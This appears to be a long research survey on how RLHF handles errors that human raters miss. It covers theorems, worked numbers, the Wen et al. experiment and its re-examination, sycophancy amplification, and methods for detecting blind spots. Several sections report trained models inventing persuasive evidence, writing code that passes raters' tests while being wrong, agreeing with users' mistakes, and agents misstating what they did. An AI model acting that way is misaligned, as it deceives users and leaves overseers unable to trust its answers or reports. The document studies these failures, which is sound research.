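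Even a complete model of the raters doesn't reveal factual errors that they never checked for. A developer may learn that raters assign a correct date a value of 2 and still not know whether Curie's prize came in 1911 or 1912. To reward the right biography, the reward model needs the true features of each output, which raters who never checked the year can't supply.

### Feedback that misleads on some prompts

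Raters can also lean in the wrong direction on certain prompts. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, calls these prompts hard and lets α be their share of the total. There are two possible worlds, which disagree about which output is better on hard prompts. Raters favour the better output on those prompts with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. On all other prompts, their choices are coin tosses. After n judgments, any learning method falls short of the best policy, in at least one of the worlds, by an average of at least:

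(γ / 4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

Here γ is the loss from using the other world's best policy, and atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent.

Despite its title, "Finite sample impossibility", Gaikwad's theorem gives a bound that shrinks quickly as judgments accumulate. With α at 5% and ε at 0.1, the bound is 0.17γ after 100 judgments and 0.004γ after 1,000. The limit therefore comes from having too few judgments, and a developer with a large budget could collect more.

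Gaikwad also proves that a developer can make the loss as small as desired with a "calibration oracle", which flags the hard prompts. The developer collects judgments only on those prompts and follows the majority. With the same α and ε, about 230 judgments would bring the loss down to 1% of γ, though the developer would have to go through about 4,600 prompts to find enough hard ones.

However, the set-up, taken literally, doesn't support this remedy. Suppose the hard prompt asks for the year of Curie's prize, and ε is 0.1. In the first world, 1911 is right, and 60% of raters choose it. In the second world, 1912 is right, but 40% choose it, so 60% again choose 1911. The votes are the same in both worlds, so no number of them can show which world is real, with or without a flag. Gaikwad's proofs instead assume that the recorded votes differ between the worlds.

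A flag helps only if the developer also knows which way the raters err. If the developer knows that most raters are wrong on flagged prompts, reversing the majority gives the right answer. A few verified answers could provide the same information.

Gaikwad doesn't consider indistinguishable pairs, but the formula also gives a sensible result for them. If raters miss the difference and guess, ε and κ are both zero, and the bound stays at γ/4 however many judgments the developer collects.

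Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a minimum error that doesn't depend on the number of labels. If there are M equally likely targets and the feedback conveys at most C bits about the right one, the chance of picking a wrong target is at least:

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

The biography with ten dates has 1,024 versions, so log₂ M is 10. A rater who checks three dates conveys at most 3 bits about which version is correct, which gives a minimum error of 60%. But the learner in this theorem gets only one such signal per target, and four raters who checked different dates could cover all ten. The limit therefore matters much more to developers whose raters all miss the same things than to those whose raters miss different things.

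### Learning to predict the evaluator

A language model may have learned the right year even when its raters don't know it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. They called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study an agent that answers questions and earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's, and 0 otherwise. They call it a *learnable mistake* when, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. They prove that in such cases, every agent with the best possible policy in training gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one.

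For example, if 60% of evaluators believe that Curie's prize came in 1912, answering 1912 earns an average reward of 0.6, and answering 1911, the correct year, earns 0.4. If only 30% believe it, answering 1911 earns 0.7. The agent therefore gains by giving the wrong year only when it can predict that most evaluators will make the same mistake. The proof also relies on an earlier theorem that sufficiently capable agents have an accurate model of their environment, so the agent would give the wrong year while knowing the right one.

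Preference pairs can create the same incentive. If 60% of raters prefer the biography with 1912, the best-fitting reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, and a policy that only maximised reward would always choose 1912 over 1911. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can change that. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to write the biography with 1911 as the one with 1912. With a penalty weight τ of 0.5, the best policy would still favour 1911 by about 1.8 to one. With τ at 0.1, it would write 1912 about 94% of the time. The theorem describes the limit in which the penalty no longer matters.

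The theorem doesn't cover errors that raters miss. If raters split evenly between 1911 and 1912, they have no shared answer for the policy to predict, and the margin favours neither year. Raters may still choose by headings or tone, and the policy can learn to predict those choices, but that is a different problem from being rewarded for a false date.

A second theorem by Friedl and colleagues concerns evaluators who are always right in training but would make mistakes elsewhere. An agent that tells the truth and an agent that predicts the evaluator then earn the same reward in training. If nothing else in the training method favors one over the other, it may produce either. For example, raters might know all the dates in the training questions but share a false belief about a less famous chemist. The two agents would give different answers only when asked about that chemist.

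The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, because real training methods may favour one kind of agent over the other. Ordinary preference data wouldn't meet the condition of perfect evaluation, since even specialists missed many planted errors. The theorem also applies only to methods that can't distinguish the two agents except by their success in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might get around it by basing feedback on a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

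## What does the trained policy do with differences its raters cannot see?

If a reward model gives the same score to correct answers and to wrong answers whose errors raters cannot see, ideal training makes both more common by the same factor. The policy still improves, because it makes fewer of the errors that raters can see, but the share of wrong answers among those that raters approve stays the same. That share rises if the reward model also gives higher scores for a feature that is more common in wrong answers. In the best-known experiment on this question, training made policies more convincing but no more accurate. A later re-examination showed that, in one of the experiment's two tasks, the policy and the reward model rarely had the information needed to get the answers right.

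### Why equally rewarded outputs keep their odds

Standard RLHF trains the policy π to maximise its average reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from output B to output A. The average reward changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes in proportion to:

τ × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

At the best policy these two quantities are equal, because otherwise a further move in one direction would improve the total. Setting them equal gives the relation that DPO uses to calculate the margin. In terms of odds, it is:

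π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

If A and B have the same reward, the last factor is 1, so their odds are the same as in the starting model. An equivalent form is π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / τ), which means multiplying each output's starting probability by exp(r(y) / τ) and rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a starting model gives correct answers 30% of the time, errors that look right 20% of the time and visible errors 50% of the time. The reward model has learned from raters who approve anything that looks right, and τ is 0.5:

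| Kind of answer | Reward | Before training | After multiplying by exp(r / τ) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 30% | 2.22 | 53% |
| Error that looks right | 1 | 20% | 1.48 | 35% |
| Visible error | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 12% |

Approval rises from 50% to 88%, but 40% of the approved answers are wrong both before and after training. Weakening the penalty can remove the remaining visible errors, but it can't raise the share of correct answers above 60%. Best-of-N has the same limit. With N = 4 and ties broken at random, raters approve 94% of the results, and 40% of those are wrong.

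Raters also seem to get worse at judging answers. They misjudge 20% of all answers before training and 35% afterwards. Their false positive rate rises from 29% (20 of every 70 wrong answers) to 75% (35 of every 47). Training has just removed most of the errors that raters could catch, and the hidden errors are no better disguised than before. Compared with the starting model, the trained policy meets Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, even though more of its answers are correct.

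### Rewards for features that go with errors

The 40% changes if the reward model gives weight to a surface feature that is more common in one kind of approved answer. Raters who choose the longer output only 52.5% of the time can teach a reward model to add 0.10 for length. Suppose that 60% of the hidden errors are long, compared with 30% of the correct answers:

| Penalty weight τ | Approved answers that are wrong, no reward for length | Approved answers that are wrong, reward of 0.10 for length |
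|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 52% |
| Close to 0 | 40% | 57% |

With a strong penalty, the preference for length has little effect. As the penalty weakens, the share of the policy's approved answers that are long approaches 100%, and most long answers that look right are wrong. The preference can also reduce errors. If 60% of correct answers but only 30% of hidden errors were long, the share of wrong answers would fall to 33% with τ at 0.1.

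Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for any kind of output to become more common. If p is its share in the starting model, training changes that share by:

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r / τ) among outputs of that kind, m₀ is the average among all other outputs, and Z is the average over all outputs. For the hidden errors in the first example, p is 0.2, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 3.40 and Z is 4.19, so their share rises by 15 percentage points, from 20% to 35%. Hidden errors become more common because they score higher than the other answers on average, although they score no higher than the correct ones.

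Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training can amplify an error only if the starting model already makes it sometimes. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for Marie Curie's prize in one biography out of a thousand. If training multiplied the odds of this error by 7.39, the model would still make it in fewer than one biography out of a hundred.

Answers with the higher average reward don't always become more common in training. Suppose half of a starting model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections have the higher average, and with τ at 2, training lowers the share of agreeing answers to 45%. With τ at 0.5, training raises that share to 85%, because the few high-scoring answers dominate the average of exp(r / τ).

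Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user by adding a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that gave the correct information, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they then used best-of-N, the selected answers agreed with the user more often as N grew on those prompts, and less often on the others.

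The researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, so the scores may differ for answers that a policy writes without such instructions. The reward favours correction on most prompts, so the 30–40% figure doesn't show that training makes a policy more sycophantic overall. But a policy trained with RLHF did agree with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from.

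### When the odds drift

The best policy under a penalty keeps the odds fixed, but real training only approximates that policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) notes that developers don't always use an explicit penalty. It still treats the formula as a reasonable model, because developers rarely train until the policy stops changing, so the policy usually stays close to where it started.

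Without a penalty, equally rewarded outputs can drift apart. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the speed of this drift for a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes:

rate of change of ln(p(A) / p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Two outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, so the more probable one becomes even more probable relative to the other.

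In the first example, the starting model gives correct answers 30% of the time and hidden errors 20%. If we treat each of the three kinds of answer as a single outcome, the share of approved answers that are wrong falls from 40% to about 32% by the time approval reaches 88%. If the two starting rates were swapped, that share would rise from 60% to about 68%. Training without a penalty thus amplifies whichever kind of approved answer the starting model gave more often, whether or not it was correct.

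Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, and argue that a penalty only pushes against it. The drift towards collapse slows as approval rises, though, because the advantages shrink towards zero. In a small simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, with two separate groups of equally rewarded actions, an ordinary reinforcement learning method kept using both groups at every penalty above zero.

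The same simulation gave a different result for self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a correct answer. At every penalty the researchers tried, the trained model settled on the group of actions that the starting model slightly favoured. The method rewards answers that resemble the one the model was shown, and that answer is more likely to be of a common kind. If a developer chose the example answers by raters' approval, some could contain errors that the raters could not see.

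*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the KL penalty is weak and rewards are equal, even the best policy tends to concentrate on a few outputs. A policy can do this and still keep the starting model's odds between equally rewarded answers. If the starting model is a hundred times as likely to write one approved answer as another, a policy that keeps those odds will hardly ever write the second.

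The derivation also assumes that each output's probability can be adjusted separately. In a language model, the same parameters produce all the outputs, so training against visible errors could also make hidden ones rarer, for example if the same tendency causes both. It could instead teach the policy to avoid only the errors raters notice, and finding out which happens requires experiments.

### More convincing but no more accurate

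*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the main experiment with human raters. In the reading task, a small language model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python solutions to difficult problems, and a solution counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average.

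The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of arguments like these and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters' verdicts.

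The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each to write tests and run the code. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
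|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Raters hadn't become careless, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for nine of the ten programming raters, though with so few people the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

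After training, the policy made up more persuasive evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one side of an argument. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some from the trained policy passed every test the rater wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the starting model's program had passed 58.3%.

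Removing visible errors raises both the error rate and the false positive rate, so higher rates don't by themselves show that a policy has learned to mislead. But in the example with fixed odds, correctness also rose, from 30% to 53%. The lack of a rise in this experiment needs another explanation.

The reward may have depended only on how convincing an answer was. Suppose half the answers are correct, and half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are convincing. If convincing answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, training with τ at 0.5 raises the share of convincing answers from 50% to 88% but leaves accuracy at 50%, because the reward model cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

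When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved, and the policy's wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### What the policy and the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results and reran the reading task with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. As in the original experiment, the reward went up and accuracy did not. But the trained policy gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

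The training code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to under 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check quotations against the passage.

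They then gave both models the full passage. This required a newer policy model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can process longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and the new instructions described a check that marks which quotations match the passage word for word. Accuracy now rose during training from 49% to 72%. (A training curve in the appendix runs from 36% to 70%, with an early dip while the policy learned the answer format.)

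To separate the effects of these changes, they went back to the shortened passages but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy needed the full passage to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the original pattern also depended on the older model or its instructions.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design. Real raters can't check a long text in a few minutes, so they considered a reward model without the passage a realistic stand-in for such raters. They said popular training software commonly shortens texts, although leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid doing so. They also said the misleading behaviour was unintended, because they had neither asked for it nor directly rewarded it.

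The first part of the reply is somewhat persuasive, because raters who have three minutes for 5,000 tokens will miss things. But the raters in the study had the passage, and even a quick search of it can expose an invented quotation. Shortening the policy's own copy only stops the policy from earning approval by being right, and doesn't simulate any limitation of raters. The original paper also didn't mention either restriction, so readers could easily mistake the experiment for ordinary RLHF.

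Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their re-examination doesn't show that the policy's remaining errors were easy to spot. Accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, as in the example with fixed odds, so a policy that is right 72% of the time could still make errors that raters miss more often than before. Chandna and colleagues also didn't retrain with the other reward model for the reading task, though that model had no access to the passage either.

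They only partly checked the programming task. They confirmed that the starting model's accuracy was similar to the original figure but didn't rerun the training. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The programming results are still the stronger half of the original evidence, because the reward's main weakness, its reliance on two easy tests, doesn't depend on the shortened descriptions.

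*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports higher ratings alongside more misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the responses contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). The ratings alone don't show whether evaluators missed these faults, because someone can notice vague wording and still be satisfied with the answer.

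### Shorter answers, more confidence

Once developers know that a reward model favours a surface feature, they can subtract that preference from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that this can strengthen another bias. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a well-regarded reward model and subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated the training four times at each setting:

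| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

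A hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" makes an answer longer, so a length penalty discourages it. Suppose that a model gives short and long answers equally often, and that 80% of the short ones are confident and 80% of the long ones are hedged. If long answers lose 0.5 points and τ is 0.5, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 64%, even though the reward gives no weight to confidence. If the reward model also scores confident answers higher, as some do, the share will rise further.

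The paper describes this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. That fits the rise in confidence, but the drop in factual accuracy could have a simpler cause. A model with less room to write may leave out reasoning or recalled facts that would have led it to the right answer. This omission matters less when the model can choose its answer from a list.

Hosking and colleagues found that raters report fewer factual errors in assertive answers. A developer who replaces a preference for length with one for confidence may therefore make errors harder for raters to notice.

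Length can also be linked to agreement. Among 14,375 answers to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could thus favour taking the user's side, but in the training experiment it did not significantly change the results of a sycophancy test.

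Standard tests can miss these side effects because they score a fixed set of answers, while the policy writes different ones. The researchers re-examined a published method for removing the effect of length. Across a whole set of answers, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the leading reward models they tested now gave shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of them this effect was stronger than the original link with length. Training compares an answer's reward only with those of other answers to the same prompt, so the correlation across the whole set was misleading.

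They also prove that no score based only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on the model the developer then trains. Of the 30 published studies of bias correction that they surveyed, none reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared without another replacing it. In five of the studies, true quality fell in at least one setting.

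Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction for sycophancy, which subtracts just enough reward from answers that agree with a user's mistake to keep them from becoming more common. They prove that it changes the trained policy as little as possible, but haven't tested it in training. The correction requires a reliable way to detect such answers. The same formula could keep hidden errors from becoming more common only if the developer could detect them, in which case penalising them directly would be simpler.

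### Signs in deployed models

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. They say this has already happened in products, through training on feedback from users rather than paid raters. The withdrawn GPT-4o update, which flattered users, shows how their approval can hide a problem, though flattery is easier to notice than a wrong date.

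More recent reports concern AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nolan's *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (2026) reports that some agents appear to cut corners and misstate what they have done. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that optimize for apparent success and seem to put very little effort into tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing.

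This is roughly what we would expect if training rewarded work that looks finished as much as work that is finished, as it did for the agent that hid failed installations. But tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so a model might show the same pattern even if it was trying its best. Redwood Research expects the lack of effort and the pursuit of apparent success to have partly separate causes. Also, the models observed were finished products, whose developers combine many kinds of training, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from human raters.

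## How can a rater blind spot be found?

A developer can plant a known error in one of two otherwise identical outputs and see whether raters choose the correct one more often than chance. Existing preference data and comparisons with experts, AI judges or other reward models can also suggest differences that raters may be missing, but these methods mostly identify candidates. To find out whether raters missed a difference or didn't care about it, the developer has to show it to them and ask whether it matters.

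### Planting a difference

The test starts with pairs that differ in one known way. To test for wrong dates, a developer could take 400 biographies with verified dates and make a copy of each with one year changed. Each pair should be about a different person, because a rater who sees two dates for Marie Curie's prize may look up the correct one before judging another pair about her.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate such errors automatically. A language model paraphrases a verified answer, software picks out names, numbers and other factual details, and the model replaces more of them at each of four levels. In an example about US Independence Day, the first level changes the date the Declaration of Independence was adopted from July 4 to August 5, 1776. By the fourth level, the answer gives the year as 1781 and has the colonies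 breaking away from Spain.

The first of these errors shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The altered text still says that Congress voted for independence two days earlier, on July 2, so it contradicts itself. A careful reader can catch the error without a source, so a developer who used it to test whether raters look up dates would overestimate how often they do.

Developers should also keep any error that a source confirms, even if reviewers can't find it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), a person inserted false information into well-rated answers and three reviewers checked the altered passages. The researchers discarded 34 cases in which the reviewers could not identify the error. This was reasonable because they wanted a reliable test for AI judges, but those cases would have been the most interesting ones in a search for blind spots.

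Next, the developer randomizes which side each output appears on and has raters choose between them, with their usual time limit and tools. Forcing a choice works better than allowing ties, because an unsure rater may call a tie despite a faint but correct impression that one output is more reliable. Asking "Which is more accurate?" tests whether raters notice the error, while their answers to "Which is better?" also depend on whether they care about it.

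Two kinds of control pair help to interpret the result. If raters also miss an absurd error, such as a Nobel Prize for Marie Curie in 2011, they probably aren't reading. Pairs of identical outputs show whether raters favour one side of the screen.

### Measuring how well raters discriminate

Suppose raters choose the correct biography in 60% of the pairs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell stimuli apart, converts this figure into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each biography gives the rater an impression of accuracy that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Correct biographies make an impression that is higher by d′ on average, and the rater picks whichever biography makes the better impression. The difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so:

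P(correct choice) = Φ(d′ / √2), which gives d′ = √2 × z(P)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse. Since z(0.6) is about 0.253, d′ is about 0.36.

A simpler model may suit dates better, because raters either look up a year or don't. If they choose correctly whenever they notice the error and guess otherwise, they notice it in a share 2P − 1 of the pairs:

| Correct choices | d′ | Pairs in which raters noticed the error, under the simpler model |
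|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 80% |

d′ allows comparisons with experiments in which people judge one output at a time, where it equals z(share of correct outputs accepted) minus z(share of incorrect outputs accepted). The programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues accepted 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 0.62. If they had been shown a correct and an incorrect version side by side, and seeing both gave them no extra help, they would have picked the correct one about 67% of the time.

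With 400 independent choices, a result of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.048). But choices by the same rater are rarely independent. If 20 raters judge 20 pairs each, and any two choices by one rater have a correlation of 0.05, the 400 choices give about as much information as 205 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±7 points.

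### When raters seem to be guessing

A result that doesn't differ significantly from 50% doesn't prove that raters are blind to the error. Suppose they choose correctly in 22 of 40 pairs, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 70%. The raters may have been guessing on every pair, but a true rate of 70% would mean they noticed the error in two pairs out of five and guessed on the rest.

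Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that raters can tell the outputs apart unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting any choices, the developer decides which rates would be close enough to guessing, say 45% to 55%. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true rate of 45% or less and the other to rule out 55% or more. At the 5% significance level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

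Passing this test takes a lot of data. With 400 choices, the 90% interval is about ±4.1 points, so raters would have to be correct between 197 and 203 times to pass. Raters who were all guessing would pass only about 27% of the time. With about 1,100 choices, they would pass 90% of the time.

Raters can also pass while still noticing some errors. If they choose correctly 54% of the time, they notice the error in 8% of pairs under the simpler model, and a reward model trained on enough of their choices could learn a slight preference for correct dates.

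*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalence test to check that rewording answers had not changed their quality. Three people rated 250 pairs of original and reworded answers on a five-point scale. The researchers tested whether the average ratings differed by less than 0.30 points, and concluded that rewording preserved the rated quality. But some of the reworded answers contained extra explanatory phrases, which readers could easily have noticed without changing their ratings. Similar average ratings show that a change makes little difference to people's overall opinion, but not that people can't see it. To show that, a developer needs to make raters choose which answer in each pair contains the change, then use an equivalence test to check that their accuracy is close to chance.

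### Showing raters the difference

If raters split evenly on which biography is better, the developer can show them the pair again, point out the two years, provide a source for 1911 and ask which biography they now prefer. This reveal test separates missed errors from indifference:

| First choices | Choices after the reveal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | Most prefer the correct biography | Raters missed the error |
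| Even split | Even split | Raters are indifferent to it |
| Most prefer the wrong biography | Most prefer the correct one | Raters misjudged the error, or missed it and chose by something else |

However, people may decide a difference matters just because someone has pointed it out. The developer can measure this effect by also pointing out trivial differences, such as "in 1911" versus "during 1911". If 70% of raters say the wrong year matters and 20% say the preposition does, most of the concern about the year is probably real.

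Raters may also stick to their first choice to look consistent. To avoid this, the developer can tell a randomly selected half of the raters about the error before they choose. If 85% of the informed raters and 52% of the others pick the correct biography, the 33-point gap estimates how much knowing about the error changes raters' choices.

The specialists in the *DeepFact* experiment in effect took a reveal test when they saw an AI fact-checker's verdicts. They corrected most of their mistakes when the AI was right but seldom gave up a correct verdict when the AI was wrong. Deference to the AI therefore probably explains only a small part of the corrections.

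The reveal test shows what matters to raters, which may differ from what matters to the people who use the output. For example, a rater who learns about a security bug may not care about it, even though the program's users would.

### Auditing existing preference data

A developer who plants an error must already suspect that raters miss it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) describes a method that finds differences between outputs in existing preference data without anyone specifying them in advance. It distinguishes *measurable* preferences, the ways in which paired outputs differ, from *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict raters' choices. A feature that varies between outputs but doesn't predict choices is a candidate blind spot.

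The method has three steps. In the first, an embedding model turns each output in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit tends to make each feature stand for one recognisable kind of difference. The first step doesn't use raters' choices, so it can include tied pairs.

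Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the outputs apart, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which output fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. Across Movva and colleagues' seven datasets, an average of about 20 of the 32 features passed.

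The last step uses logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to raters' choices, leaving out ties:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, z is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, ℓ is A's word count minus B's, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts choices when the difference in length stays the same.

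The method found some strong expressed preferences. On Chatbot Arena, formatting such as headings and lists raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. In many of the refusal cases, voters preferred an unsafe answer to a justified refusal.

Weak coefficients are better candidates for blind spots than strong ones, but they can also reflect indifference. In Community Alignment, a dataset of answers that express different values, whether an answer discussed food had almost no effect on raters' choices (|β| = 0.02). The effect also varied little between raters, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.42 for a preference between paragraphs and lists, so opposite tastes were not cancelling each other out. Raters can hardly read about restaurants without noticing that the subject is food, so indifference is a much more likely explanation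 than blindness.

A coefficient near zero can also mean that raters wanted the feature in answers to some prompts and not others, or that there are too few data. If the two answers differ on a feature in 12% of 1,000 pairs, only 120 pairs provide direct evidence about it, and the 95% interval for its win rate is about ±9 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the interval shrinks to about ±3 points.

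A feature can predict raters' choices without causing them, because raters may have responded to something else that tends to occur with it. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlations.

The method is poorly suited to factual errors, which raters often miss. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. Two biographies that differ in one digit have almost the same embedding, so a wrong year is unlikely to become one of the 32 features. The features also leave out much that raters respond to. On HH-RLHF, their advantage over chance in predicting raters' choices was only 30% of a reward model's. To audit for wrong dates, a developer would have to check the dates first and add the results to the regression, as researchers did with citations on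 Search Arena.

An audit also can't cover a difference that the pairs don't contain. If both outputs always give the same wrong year, a developer can't tell from raters' choices whether they would have noticed the error. What a developer can learn therefore depends on how the outputs were generated. The answers in PRISM came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment came from one model with instructions to express diverse values, and differed more in topic. Because the first two steps don't need raters' choices, a developer can check for the right kind of variation before paying for ratings.

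### Comparing raters with a finer judge

A developer can find a rater blind spot by using a finer judge, one that can tell apart outputs that look the same to the raters. The judge reviews pairs that the raters have already compared, and the developer looks for kinds of difference on which the judge consistently picks one side while the raters call a tie or split between the two. The judge can be an expert, a person with more time, an AI model or a set of known answers.

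Known answers are the most direct reference, but they can be faulty. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked CoderEval, a collection of 460 programming problems with tests. For 59 problems, the reference solution failed its own tests. For another 27, the tests accepted an empty function or one that only returned a fixed value. The researchers dropped all 86 problems because they might otherwise have blamed a judge for correctly rejecting a program that passed a bad test.

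More time and training can bring people close to a reliable standard on suitable tasks. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students spent about six minutes on each case, and a second person verified each verdict. Three annotators averaged an F1 score of 95.7 out of 100 on a check of 210 cases, which requires finding most errors and raising few false alarms. But the researchers had chosen tasks that people could judge objectively by reading the prompt and answer carefully. The score also measures agreement between people, so an error that everyone missed would not lower it.

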